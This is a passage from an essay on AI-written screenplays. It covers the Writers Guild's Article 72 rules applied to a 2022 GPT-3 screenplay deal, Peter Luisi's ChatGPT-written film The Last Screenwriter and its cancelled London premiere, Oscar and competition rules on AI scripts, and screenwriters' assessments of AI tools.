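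The Guild had other priorities in 2026. Its health fund was in trouble, and WGA estimates that the new terms will bring the fund at least $321 million in extra contributions, mostly from the companies. The eastern Guild says the negotiators accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one to get that money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary of the deal fairly light on AI, which it considered the biggest sticking point and expected to become more contentious. The new agreement runs until 1 May 2030, so the definitions the two sides wrote in 2023, when GPT-4 was released, will probably have to last seven years.

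This makes August's impatience in 2023 look sensible. If the Guild had waited one more round of negotiations, it would have been asking for the basic definitions while trying to rescue its health plan.

Most of the Writers Guild's recent action on AI training has been outside the contract. In December 2024, the Guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, asking them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. In October 2026, it joined two briefs supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

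### The 2022 deal under today's rules

If Follows and Camargo-Molina signed the same deal now with a signatory producer, the model couldn't receive the credit because it isn't a person. That answers part of August's question about the writer of record, but it doesn't prove that the two men would be the writers.

Under Article 72, written material that AI produces is not literary material. But if a writer uses AI with the company's consent while preparing written material, the result is literary material and does not count as "produced" by AI. The two men were contracted as writers, they used GPT-3 and their producer knew it. If the second rule covers them, they would get the credit, the minimum fee and any residuals, just as they did under their lawyers' theory that "there is no AI". The lawyers' position in 2022 was roughly the one the Guild and the studios wrote down a year later.

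The consent rule seems to be meant for a writer who gets some help from AI, but Follows and Camargo-Molina said they wrote none of the script. Article 72 doesn't specify how much a person has to contribute before "using" AI becomes letting it produce the script. A producer who wanted to avoid paying the minimum could cite Follows's announcement and argue that if GPT-3 did everything from the idea to the last line of dialogue, then the AI produced the material, and the producer has not received any literary material to pay for. Follows and Camargo-Molina would have to reply that writing the code, or choosing the model, was part of preparing a script. They might win, particularly if their contract named them as the writers, but they would have to play down the claim that made the project interesting, that AI wrote the whole script.

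The phrase "any prior MBA" could even extend this dispute back to 2022, when the 2020 agreement was in force. The sentence protecting writers who use AI with consent has no such phrase. This probably doesn't affect money the producer had already promised by contract, but it could matter if the credit were still contested.

If the men count as writers, they would be paid the same as the writers of an original script, even though no human thought of the story. The rules about company-supplied AI text also apply when a writer uses AI with consent, so the producer couldn't argue that the model's idea was assigned material and pay the men less for developing it.

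The producer couldn't have insisted on GPT-3, however. The contract could permit the two men to use a model but could not make their employment depend on it. If Follows and Camargo-Molina had given up on the program after a month and written the treatment themselves, the producer could hardly have complained, despite paying for an AI-written film. In 2022 the rule against human editing was apparently the men's own, and as a private rule it would still be legal.

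They would also need to ask before sending the producer's story to an outside AI company. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, warns that the terms of public AI tools may allow the model to be trained on anything a user types in, and advises writers to check their employer's policy. The 2022 script was secret, but the program had to send parts of it to OpenAI with every request, and a cautious studio might refuse permission for that reason alone.

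The two men had told their producer about GPT-3, but it is unclear whether the producer would have to tell a new writer asked to turn their treatment into a first draft. Article 72 requires the company to disclose that AI produced the text. But if the treatment counts as literary material because the men used AI with consent, then under the same article AI did not produce it, and on a literal reading the producer would not have to disclose it. The Guild reads the duty more broadly. It tells members that companies have to disclose anything that incorporates AI-generated material, and its guide includes AI-generated notes. On that view, the producer would have to tell the new writer about both the treatment and any notes from GPT-3 that came with it. The Guild's reading is more sensible, but the contract doesn't clearly support it.

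Follows had predicted that studios would avoid all this by hiring a "computer technician" to operate the machine. Article 72 only partly closes that loophole. The technician could still run the model without earning a writer's fee, and the agreement does not include Follows's proposal that any operator should count as a writer. But the output would not be literary material, so the studio would still have to pay the full screenplay minimum to the first writer who worked on it.

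A studio would save money with an AI script only if it never hired a writer at all. No sentence in Article 72 forbids a signatory to generate a script and shoot it as it stands. The Guild's summary for members says that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but only because the agreement's definition of literary material excludes whatever AI writes. *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the rules as covering projects for which a producer hires a Guild writer. The Guild would surely fight a film shot from an unrevised AI script, perhaps under other parts of the agreement, and the studio would probably own no American copyright in the script. For now, that may deter studios more than anything in Article 72 does.

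A company that has not signed the basic agreement is not bound by these rules. It could order an AI-written screenplay, require writers to use a particular model, pay them as technicians, or hire someone to polish the result for any fee that person would accept. It could also credit the model as the writer, much as Sharp and Goodwin did with Benjamin. Most foreign producers and independent films made without union writers are also not bound by the rules.

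## AI-written features and tests of AI screenwriting since 2023

The Swiss director Peter Luisi, who had no American union to satisfy, credited ChatGPT as the only writer of his 2024 feature *The Last Screenwriter*. In some ways it is the film Follows and Camargo-Molina had set out to write. It is much easier to examine than theirs because Luisi published the script, his prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

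### How ChatGPT wrote *The Last Screenwriter*

Luisi had co-written *Vitus*, Switzerland's Oscar entry in 2007, and had directed eight features. Screen Daily reports that two public funds automatically gave him $745,000 for his next project because the latest, the comedy *Bon Schuur Ticino*, was a hit in Switzerland. He put the money into *The Last Screenwriter*, which had a budget of $850,000 including contributions in kind. Since he received the grants because of his previous film's success, probably nobody had to read ChatGPT's script and decide that it was worth paying for, whereas the producer in 2022 chose to buy a treatment.

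Luisi began by asking ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, for the plot of a feature about a screenwriter who discovers that AI writes better than he does. He and his co-producer, David Luisi, describe the next steps in *The Screenplay*, a page on the website for *The Last Screenwriter*. After ChatGPT produced a plot, they asked it for characters and then an outline. They then gave it each step of the outline and asked for the full scene.

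They worked in pieces because ChatGPT could give only fairly short answers. The Luisis explained that they couldn't yet simply tell it to write a feature-length movie. Follows and Camargo-Molina had met a similar limit with GPT-3 and had written a program to pass the pieces along, while Luisi did this by hand in a chat window. The writing took five days, from 18 to 22 December 2023, and he shot the film in January.

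The first outline didn't produce enough material for a feature. The Luisis asked for an outline three more times, requested extra scenes and twists, and chose from the results. The script on Wikimedia Commons is still only 61 pages long, while a feature script is usually about a hundred, and the film lasts about 75 minutes.

In the story, a studio executive introduces a successful screenwriter called Jack to an AI writing system. Later the executive offers him three times his usual rate to write a script using only that system. Jack accepts, the system credits the script to him, and the film breaks box-office records. This part of the story closely resembles the 2022 deal, although Follows and Camargo-Molina got only the Guild minimum. Jack then loses his wife, his job and his mentor. He smashes the system with a baseball bat, finds an old typewriter in the basement and can write again. At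 the end he tells the audience that "the human touch is irreplaceable".

Luisi had asked for a story about a writer who realises that a machine is better than he is, but in the finished film the writer turns out to be better. The reversal is a respectable ending, though it is also a reassuring message for a chatbot to write on this subject. ChatGPT repeated the message in the press kit, where its "statement of the screenwriter" promised that technology can never replace human creativity. GPT-4 kept to its premise for most of the film before replacing it with a more comfortable one, whereas GPT-3 had dropped the baker's allergy to his girlfriend within a few lines.

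### Luisi's rules and the rules of 2022

In *The Project*, Luisi explains that he was not allowed to mix scenes, rearrange actions or words, or add any ideas of his own. On set, neither he nor the actors could change a word. He let himself choose among ChatGPT's scenes and shorten them, mostly by trimming repetitive dialogue, and he compares this to the work of a director or film editor.

| | The 2022 project | *The Last Screenwriter* |
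|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-4, through ChatGPT |
| First idea | The model | Luisi |
| Notes on the drafts | The model | Luisi |
| Choice of scenes | No human choice, by the pair's account | Luisi |
| Cuts | No human cuts, by the pair's account | Luisi |
| New or altered lines by a person | None, by the pair's account | None, by Luisi's account |
| Writing credit | The two men, by contract | ChatGPT |
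| Available to the public | A description of the method | Prompts, answers, script and film |

The Luisis call the first prompt their only creative input as screenwriters, but some of the later prompts that Screen Daily printed also contain ideas. In one, Luisi suggested adding a scene in which Jack has a deep conversation with the AI system, and asked ChatGPT for ten subjects they could discuss. In another, he told ChatGPT that its outline needed more plot twists. Producers give human writers this kind of note, but Follows had ruled out any human feedback.

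In a third prompt, Luisi asked for an inciting incident, two turning points, a midpoint and a climax. These are the standard parts of a plot in screenwriting manuals, so if the film feels conventional, his instructions are part of the reason.

His main influence was probably his choice of scenes, because he had several outlines and spare twists and could not use everything. The Luisis say they never rearranged scenes, but somebody had to decide where each added scene went, and it is hard to see how they avoided doing so unless ChatGPT chose the places.

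Their argument about the credit is only half convincing. They cite a rule of the leading writers' unions that whoever supplies the original idea must also write at least 30% of the script to get a screenplay credit. The rule is a good reason not to credit Luisi, who wrote none of the script. But it doesn't make ChatGPT a screenwriter, and the American Guild's agreement doesn't allow a machine to be one.

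The Luisis took a screenshot of every prompt and answer. They admit that someone could fake a screenshot, and suggest that the best proof is to give ChatGPT the same synopsis, characters and prompt, because it will write a comparable scene. This would prove only that ChatGPT could have written the script. Still, anyone can compare a scene in the film with the original answer and see what Luisi cut. Luisi's experiment was looser than the 2022 project, but it is more informative because the 2022 project doesn't allow this comparison.

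### The cancelled premiere

Luisi booked the Prince Charles Cinema in London for a first screening on 23 June 2024. He told Screen Daily that the cinema had watched the film before agreeing, and that he had paid it to advertise the event to its regular audience. After the first post on X, the cinema rang to say that it couldn't keep advertising because the reactions were so negative, but that the screening could go ahead. The next morning, after 160 people had complained overnight, it rang again to cancel.

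In a statement quoted in BBC's *London cinema drops AI-written film after backlash*, the cinema said it had taken the booking because the film-maker hoped to discuss AI and its negative impact on the arts. It cancelled because many in its audience were worried about "the use of AI in place of a writer". The public had not yet been able to see the film, so the complaints are evidence of how people felt about an AI writer, not of how well it wrote. The producer in 2022 might have faced similar complaints after naming the project.

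Luisi said he was almost happy about the cancellation, because he had worried that people would come and boo. He held a screening for family and friends instead, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT wrote a movie and yes, it freaked people out*, and released the film free on YouTube on 5 July.

The Locarno festival had also turned the film down. Luisi hadn't heard why, but he suspected that festivals were afraid of having to justify picking a computer's film over a person's. He may be right, though festivals also reject plenty of films by people. More importantly, he couldn't get insurance against claims that the film infringed somebody's intellectual property. A director who is giving his film away may accept that risk, but a Hollywood producer who needs a distributor would find it much harder to do so.

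### Was it any good?

Luisi told Screen Daily that the script was "scarily good" and that everyone was astonished by it. On the film's website, he calls it almost unbelievably good for something a computer wrote. Kevin Maher gave the film two stars out of five in *The Times* and found it "bizarre, unintentionally hilarious and certainly worthy of exhibition".

Luisi wanted to find out how good an AI-written film could be, so he hired professional actors and crew to keep poor execution from spoiling the script. This was sensible, but good actors can also make a script seem better than it is, as *Sunspring* had shown. Viewers also saw only the scenes that an experienced director had selected and trimmed, which, if he did it well, made the film better than ChatGPT's unedited pages.

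### *The Diary of Sisyphus*

Luisi presented *The Last Screenwriter* as the first known film made from a feature-length AI script. In a statement on the website, the producers went further, saying that humans had written every previous feature in over 125 years. By then, a similar claim had been made for an Italian film, *The Diary of Sisyphus*.

The entry for *The Diary of Sisyphus* on FilmFreeway, a site for festival submissions, calls it the world's first feature written by an artificial intelligence and gives a completion date of 15 February 2023, ten months before Luisi's first prompt. Filmitalia, an Italian film database, lists the film as *Il diario di Sisifo* and says it was ready only in September 2023, still before that prompt. Both entries name GPT-Neo as the writer and give a running time of just under two hours. The film premiered publicly at a festival in Arezzo on 9 November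 2023 and reached Italian cinemas the following January, while Luisi was shooting his own film.

The Italian film-makers may have been ahead of Follows. Their trailer was out by early November 2022, around the time he announced a deal that guaranteed ten pages.

GPT-Neo was a free alternative to GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI. The director, Mateusz Miroslaw Lis, was studying engineering at the University of Padua and was particularly interested in AI. The film-makers gave the model a synopsis, the plot lines and the scenes they wanted, and the model wrote the script except for the opening monologue. The claim to be first is therefore reasonable if writing a film means writing the words, but it doesn't meet the standard that Follows and Camargo-Molina had set, because people worked out the story.

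*Impossible Things* had divided the work the other way round, with software supplying plot points and people apparently writing the dialogue. *The Last Screenwriter* comes closer than either to being a feature whose plot and words both came from a model, though Luisi supplied the premise, gave notes and chose the scenes.

Lis had also picked a story in which mistakes are hard to spot. Adam, a college student in an existential crisis, has a series of absurd encounters while looking for the meaning of life. A forgotten clue ruins a detective story, but viewers of a film like this may not be sure that a loss of direction is a mistake. The Italian magazine *Sentieri Selvaggi* praised the photography and called the film "mechanical poetry", but also found it slow and at times surreal.

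### Films with AI pictures

People often use "AI film" to mean a film with computer-generated pictures, even though its script may be written entirely by humans. In October 2025, the producer Andrea Iervolino announced *The Sweet Idleness* and promoted it as the first feature directed by an AI, which he had named FellinAI. The film's credited writer is a person, Andrea Buglione.

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is harder to classify. Zack London, who makes YouTube videos as Gossip Goblin, planned to release this science fiction anthology in American cinemas on 4 December 2026. mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026) calls it completely AI-generated, which is too strong, because the article also reports that the musician Grimes supplied her own voice. The article doesn't name a screenwriter, and London may have written the script himself. Without a credit or a statement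 from him, there is no good reason to count the script as AI-written. If a model did write it, an anthology would be an easier test than a single plot of the same length, because each story can start afresh.

Audiences may object as much to AI-generated images as to AI-written scripts. In the same month that the Prince Charles cancelled its screening of Luisi's film, people at the Annecy animation festival booed a music video with AI-generated images. But the two kinds of film are evidence of different abilities, because a model can draw a convincing character without being able to plot a story.

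### Prizes and competitions

The Academy, which awards the Oscars, was neutral on AI at first. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, which covers films from 2025, states that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how central a human had been to the creative authorship.

A year later the Academy was stricter about scripts. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) require a screenplay to be "human-authored" to compete in the writing categories. The Academy can also ask film-makers for more information about how they used AI and what people wrote. The researchers August mentioned expect AI to produce Oscar-calibre screenplays by the end of 2027, but those screenplays couldn't win an Oscar under these rules.

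The announcement doesn't specify how much of a script a person must write, and the hard cases will depend on that. The requirement applies only to the writing awards, so a film with an AI script could apparently still compete for its photography or music. London planned to enter *Gods Don't Give Gifts* for the animation award, and the screenplay rule alone wouldn't prevent that.

If the 2022 screenplay were submitted to the Academy, it would nominally have two human authors, because the contract gave Follows and Camargo-Molina the writing credit. But they had publicly announced that no human wrote it, and the Academy could read this on Follows's website.

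Amateur writers met such rules earlier. The Academy also runs the Nicholl Fellowships, a competition that awards up to five unknown screenwriters $35,000 each. The Academy's *How to Apply* gives the 2024 rules, which excluded any script with AI-generated dialogue, characters or scene description. That list didn't mention plots, so a writer who got an outline from ChatGPT and wrote every scene personally might have argued that the script was eligible. But the script also had to be the entrant's own original work. Even with two human writers, a script was barred if one had developed the idea and the other had written the screenplay.

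*The Last Screenwriter* would have failed on dialogue, characters and description. At 61 pages, it was also nine pages too short.

The Academy no longer takes Nicholl entries directly from the public. *Nicholl Fellowships in Screenwriting Program Details* explains that in 2026 writers had to apply through the Black List, a service that helps screenwriters get noticed, or the Writers Guild Foundation. Together, the two could take up to 4,500 scripts and recommend 45. Each has its own judging process, so they presumably do much of the checking for AI.

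Other partners look for candidates themselves. One of them is the International Sámi Film Institute (ISFI), whose *Open Call* requires entrants to be human and not to represent an AI agent.

Smaller competitions can be stricter still. DaVinci International Film Festival's *AI-Generated Scripts Prohibited* disqualifies scripts written or even edited with the help of AI tools, and entrants must affirm that they haven't used AI in any form. Read literally, the rule could exclude a writer who used a modern grammar checker to fix commas. The festival says it uses advanced techniques to detect AI text, but it doesn't describe them there or say how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Luisi and Follows were open about using AI, but judges can't watch people write, so these bans depend heavily on entrants telling the truth.

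### What has changed since GPT-3

Most of the practical obstacles that shaped the 2022 project are gone. A full screenplay is roughly 27,000 tokens long, and GPT-3 could process at most about 4,000 at once. A current model with a 200,000-token context window can fit the script, a complete rewrite and several pages of notes in less than a third of that window.

The model can reread scene 3 while it writes scene 20, so a brother can recognise his sister's coat even if the outline didn't mention it. The model can also read the finished script and give notes on whether the middle is too slow.

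A larger window alone would not have solved Luisi's problem, because he was also limited by the length of each answer. Agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, can work around this. An agent can write part of a script to a file, read it back, choose the next step and continue for hours. Asked for a feature film, it might write an outline, draft thirty scenes, find in the last one that the hero needs a reason to distrust the sister, and go back to add one to the first.

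Follows and Camargo-Molina had fixed the order of the work in their Python program, but an agent can decide whether to begin with a character or a plot, how many rounds of notes to do and when to stop. Someone repeating their experiment in 2026 could replace the program with a request to write a feature-length movie, an approach the Luisis had to rule out. The claim of "no human input" would then be much easier to defend, because the person would still have chosen the model and asked for a film but would not have designed the writing process.

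It is less clear that these changes make the script good. Agents have become very capable programmers partly because they can run their code, see what failed, fix it and try again. Camargo-Molina had taken GPT-3's ability to write code as a promising sign for screenwriting. But an agent can't run a screenplay to find out where the audience gets bored. It can ask a model for feedback, as the two men's program did, or ask a person.

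A model also doesn't always use all the information in its context. GPT-3 failed to account for the baker's allergy even though the whole conversation was still in its context. Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but a model that retains a detail may still not treat it as important.

### What writers found when they tried it

August, who was unimpressed by GPT-3's scenes in 2022, later discussed an AI-written scene in which a detective called Blanc begins an investigation. He conceded that it wasn't nonsense, that you could follow what was happening and that the characters seemed to be talking to each other. But he found no nuance or motivation in it, and called it "a simulacrum" of a scene.

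The makers of *RENO*, a short science fiction film about an AI, had a similar complaint about the models of 2023 and 2024. For *Redefining roles*, Amy Spencer interviewed two of them, creative director Rob Hifle and technologist James Pollock, at three stages of production. Pollock asked language models for science fiction plots about people who trust technology blindly. He wanted "an interesting nugget" that would make the team see its ideas differently, but usually got a list of plots.

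The team also gave a model a description of RENO, the AI in the story, and talked to it while playing the heroine, Suki. They found the answers funny, but the answers weren't much use for the story. Hifle thought they followed logical patterns and lacked the contradictions that make a character compelling. The model also kept making RENO cold and hyper-logical, like many earlier film robots.

Progress in the technology didn't always help the team. They had begun with images from Midjourney, whose early versions were abstract enough to leave room for the team's own ideas. Later versions produced polished, cinematic pictures that were harder to depart from. Pollock said they had "somewhat painted" themselves into a corner, and they threw out much of the story. A fluent ten-page treatment could have the same effect on a writer, because it looks finished before anyone has decided whether the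 idea is good.

These are the opinions of two people at one visual effects company about one short film. They also wanted help with their own story, rather than a script written entirely by a model. Their experience can't show how a model from late 2026 would handle a feature.

A columnist in Script Magazine's *Script Gods Must Die* describes working with a chatbot he calls Luna. If he asks for ten ideas, perhaps two are usable, with big changes. He then gets a two-page outline and discards 80% of it, but keeps an angle or two he would never have thought of. He finds Luna fast and impossible to stump. He says it can't write human dialogue because it doesn't understand subtext, the things characters mean but don't say, but that it is better at dialogue for AI characters.

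Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, tried almost the same test, and the AI scored much higher. According to Singh's *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write* (2026), he asked an AI for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film, liked five, and thought three were as good as his own. He chose one, and the AI divided it into three acts and more than forty scenes.

Then Schrader asked for the opening scene. It began with a house at night, a BMW outside and a break in the clouds that showed how the light fell on the car. He recognised that the description was economical, giving a director and a cinematographer only what they needed. In November 2026 he told *The Guardian* that he "got scared" and left the table.

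Schrader is an unusually good judge of imitations of his own style, but he knew that a machine had written this one, and fifty years of his films were available for it to imitate. He also stopped after the opening. In 2022, Jacob Vaus had found that GPT-3 was good at beginnings and that the problems started later. Schrader's test is good evidence that the ideas and the prose have improved, but it doesn't show how well AI would write the other forty scenes.

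The difference Singh sees depends on history that isn't on the page. Schrader used the cab in *Taxi Driver* to describe a particular kind of loneliness, and he can explain where it came from, whereas the BMW has no such history. That history matters to anyone who cares about why a person writes, but viewers would see only a car in a driveway. It would matter to them if a writer with something to say makes different choices over two hours, and a single opening scene is too short to show that.

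Scott Myers, who has been a screenwriter for forty years, is more fed up than scared. In *AI-AI-GO!* (Myers, 2026), a 3 December post on the Black List's blog, he attacks Screenburn, a writing program with optional AI. Writers answer questions about their characters, story and format, and the program uses the answers to lay out a story arc. It also scores where the script is likely to keep or lose viewers. Its founders say that more than 600 writers and five studios that make microdramas, very short serials for phones, have used a test version.

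Myers isn't impressed by 600 writers when the Guild has 21,000 members, or by the microdrama studios, whose stories he considers formulaic. The founders mention a well-known showrunner and an established British production company but can't name them, and Myers assumes the showrunner and the company are embarrassed. They may be, but people in film keep quiet about plenty of deals, and Follows's producer has stayed anonymous for four years.

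One founder, identified as Viken, points out that writers must agree before the AI reads any part of a script and can use the program without the AI. The other, Kriel, understands why individual writers resist but thinks that people with a technical skill need to keep up with technology. The phrase "technical skill" annoys Myers most. He remembers Dramatica, a 1990s program that produced a psychological profile of a character from about fifty yes-or-no questions, and he thinks Screenburn repeats its mistake.

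Myers may be right about Screenburn, but the comparison with Dramatica doesn't fit what Schrader did. Schrader asked for ideas, without filling in a questionnaire, and got three he would have been happy to think of himself. Myers also says that audiences can immediately recognize a formula, and cites young people going to the cinema as evidence. They may well go for authenticity, as he believes, but that doesn't show they could tell which of two unfamiliar scripts was written by AI.

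His better argument is about how writers work. He quotes Tony Gilroy, who wrote *Michael Clayton*, on producing fifty bad pages before he knows what he is doing, and Alvin Sargent on free-associating for pages until something comes alive. Both start with a mess and organise it later. GPT-3 had to work in the opposite order because it needed an outline to write a long script, and Luisi took ChatGPT through the same steps. A current agent could write fifty bad pages in a few minutes and throw them away, but it would still have to identify which line was worth keeping.
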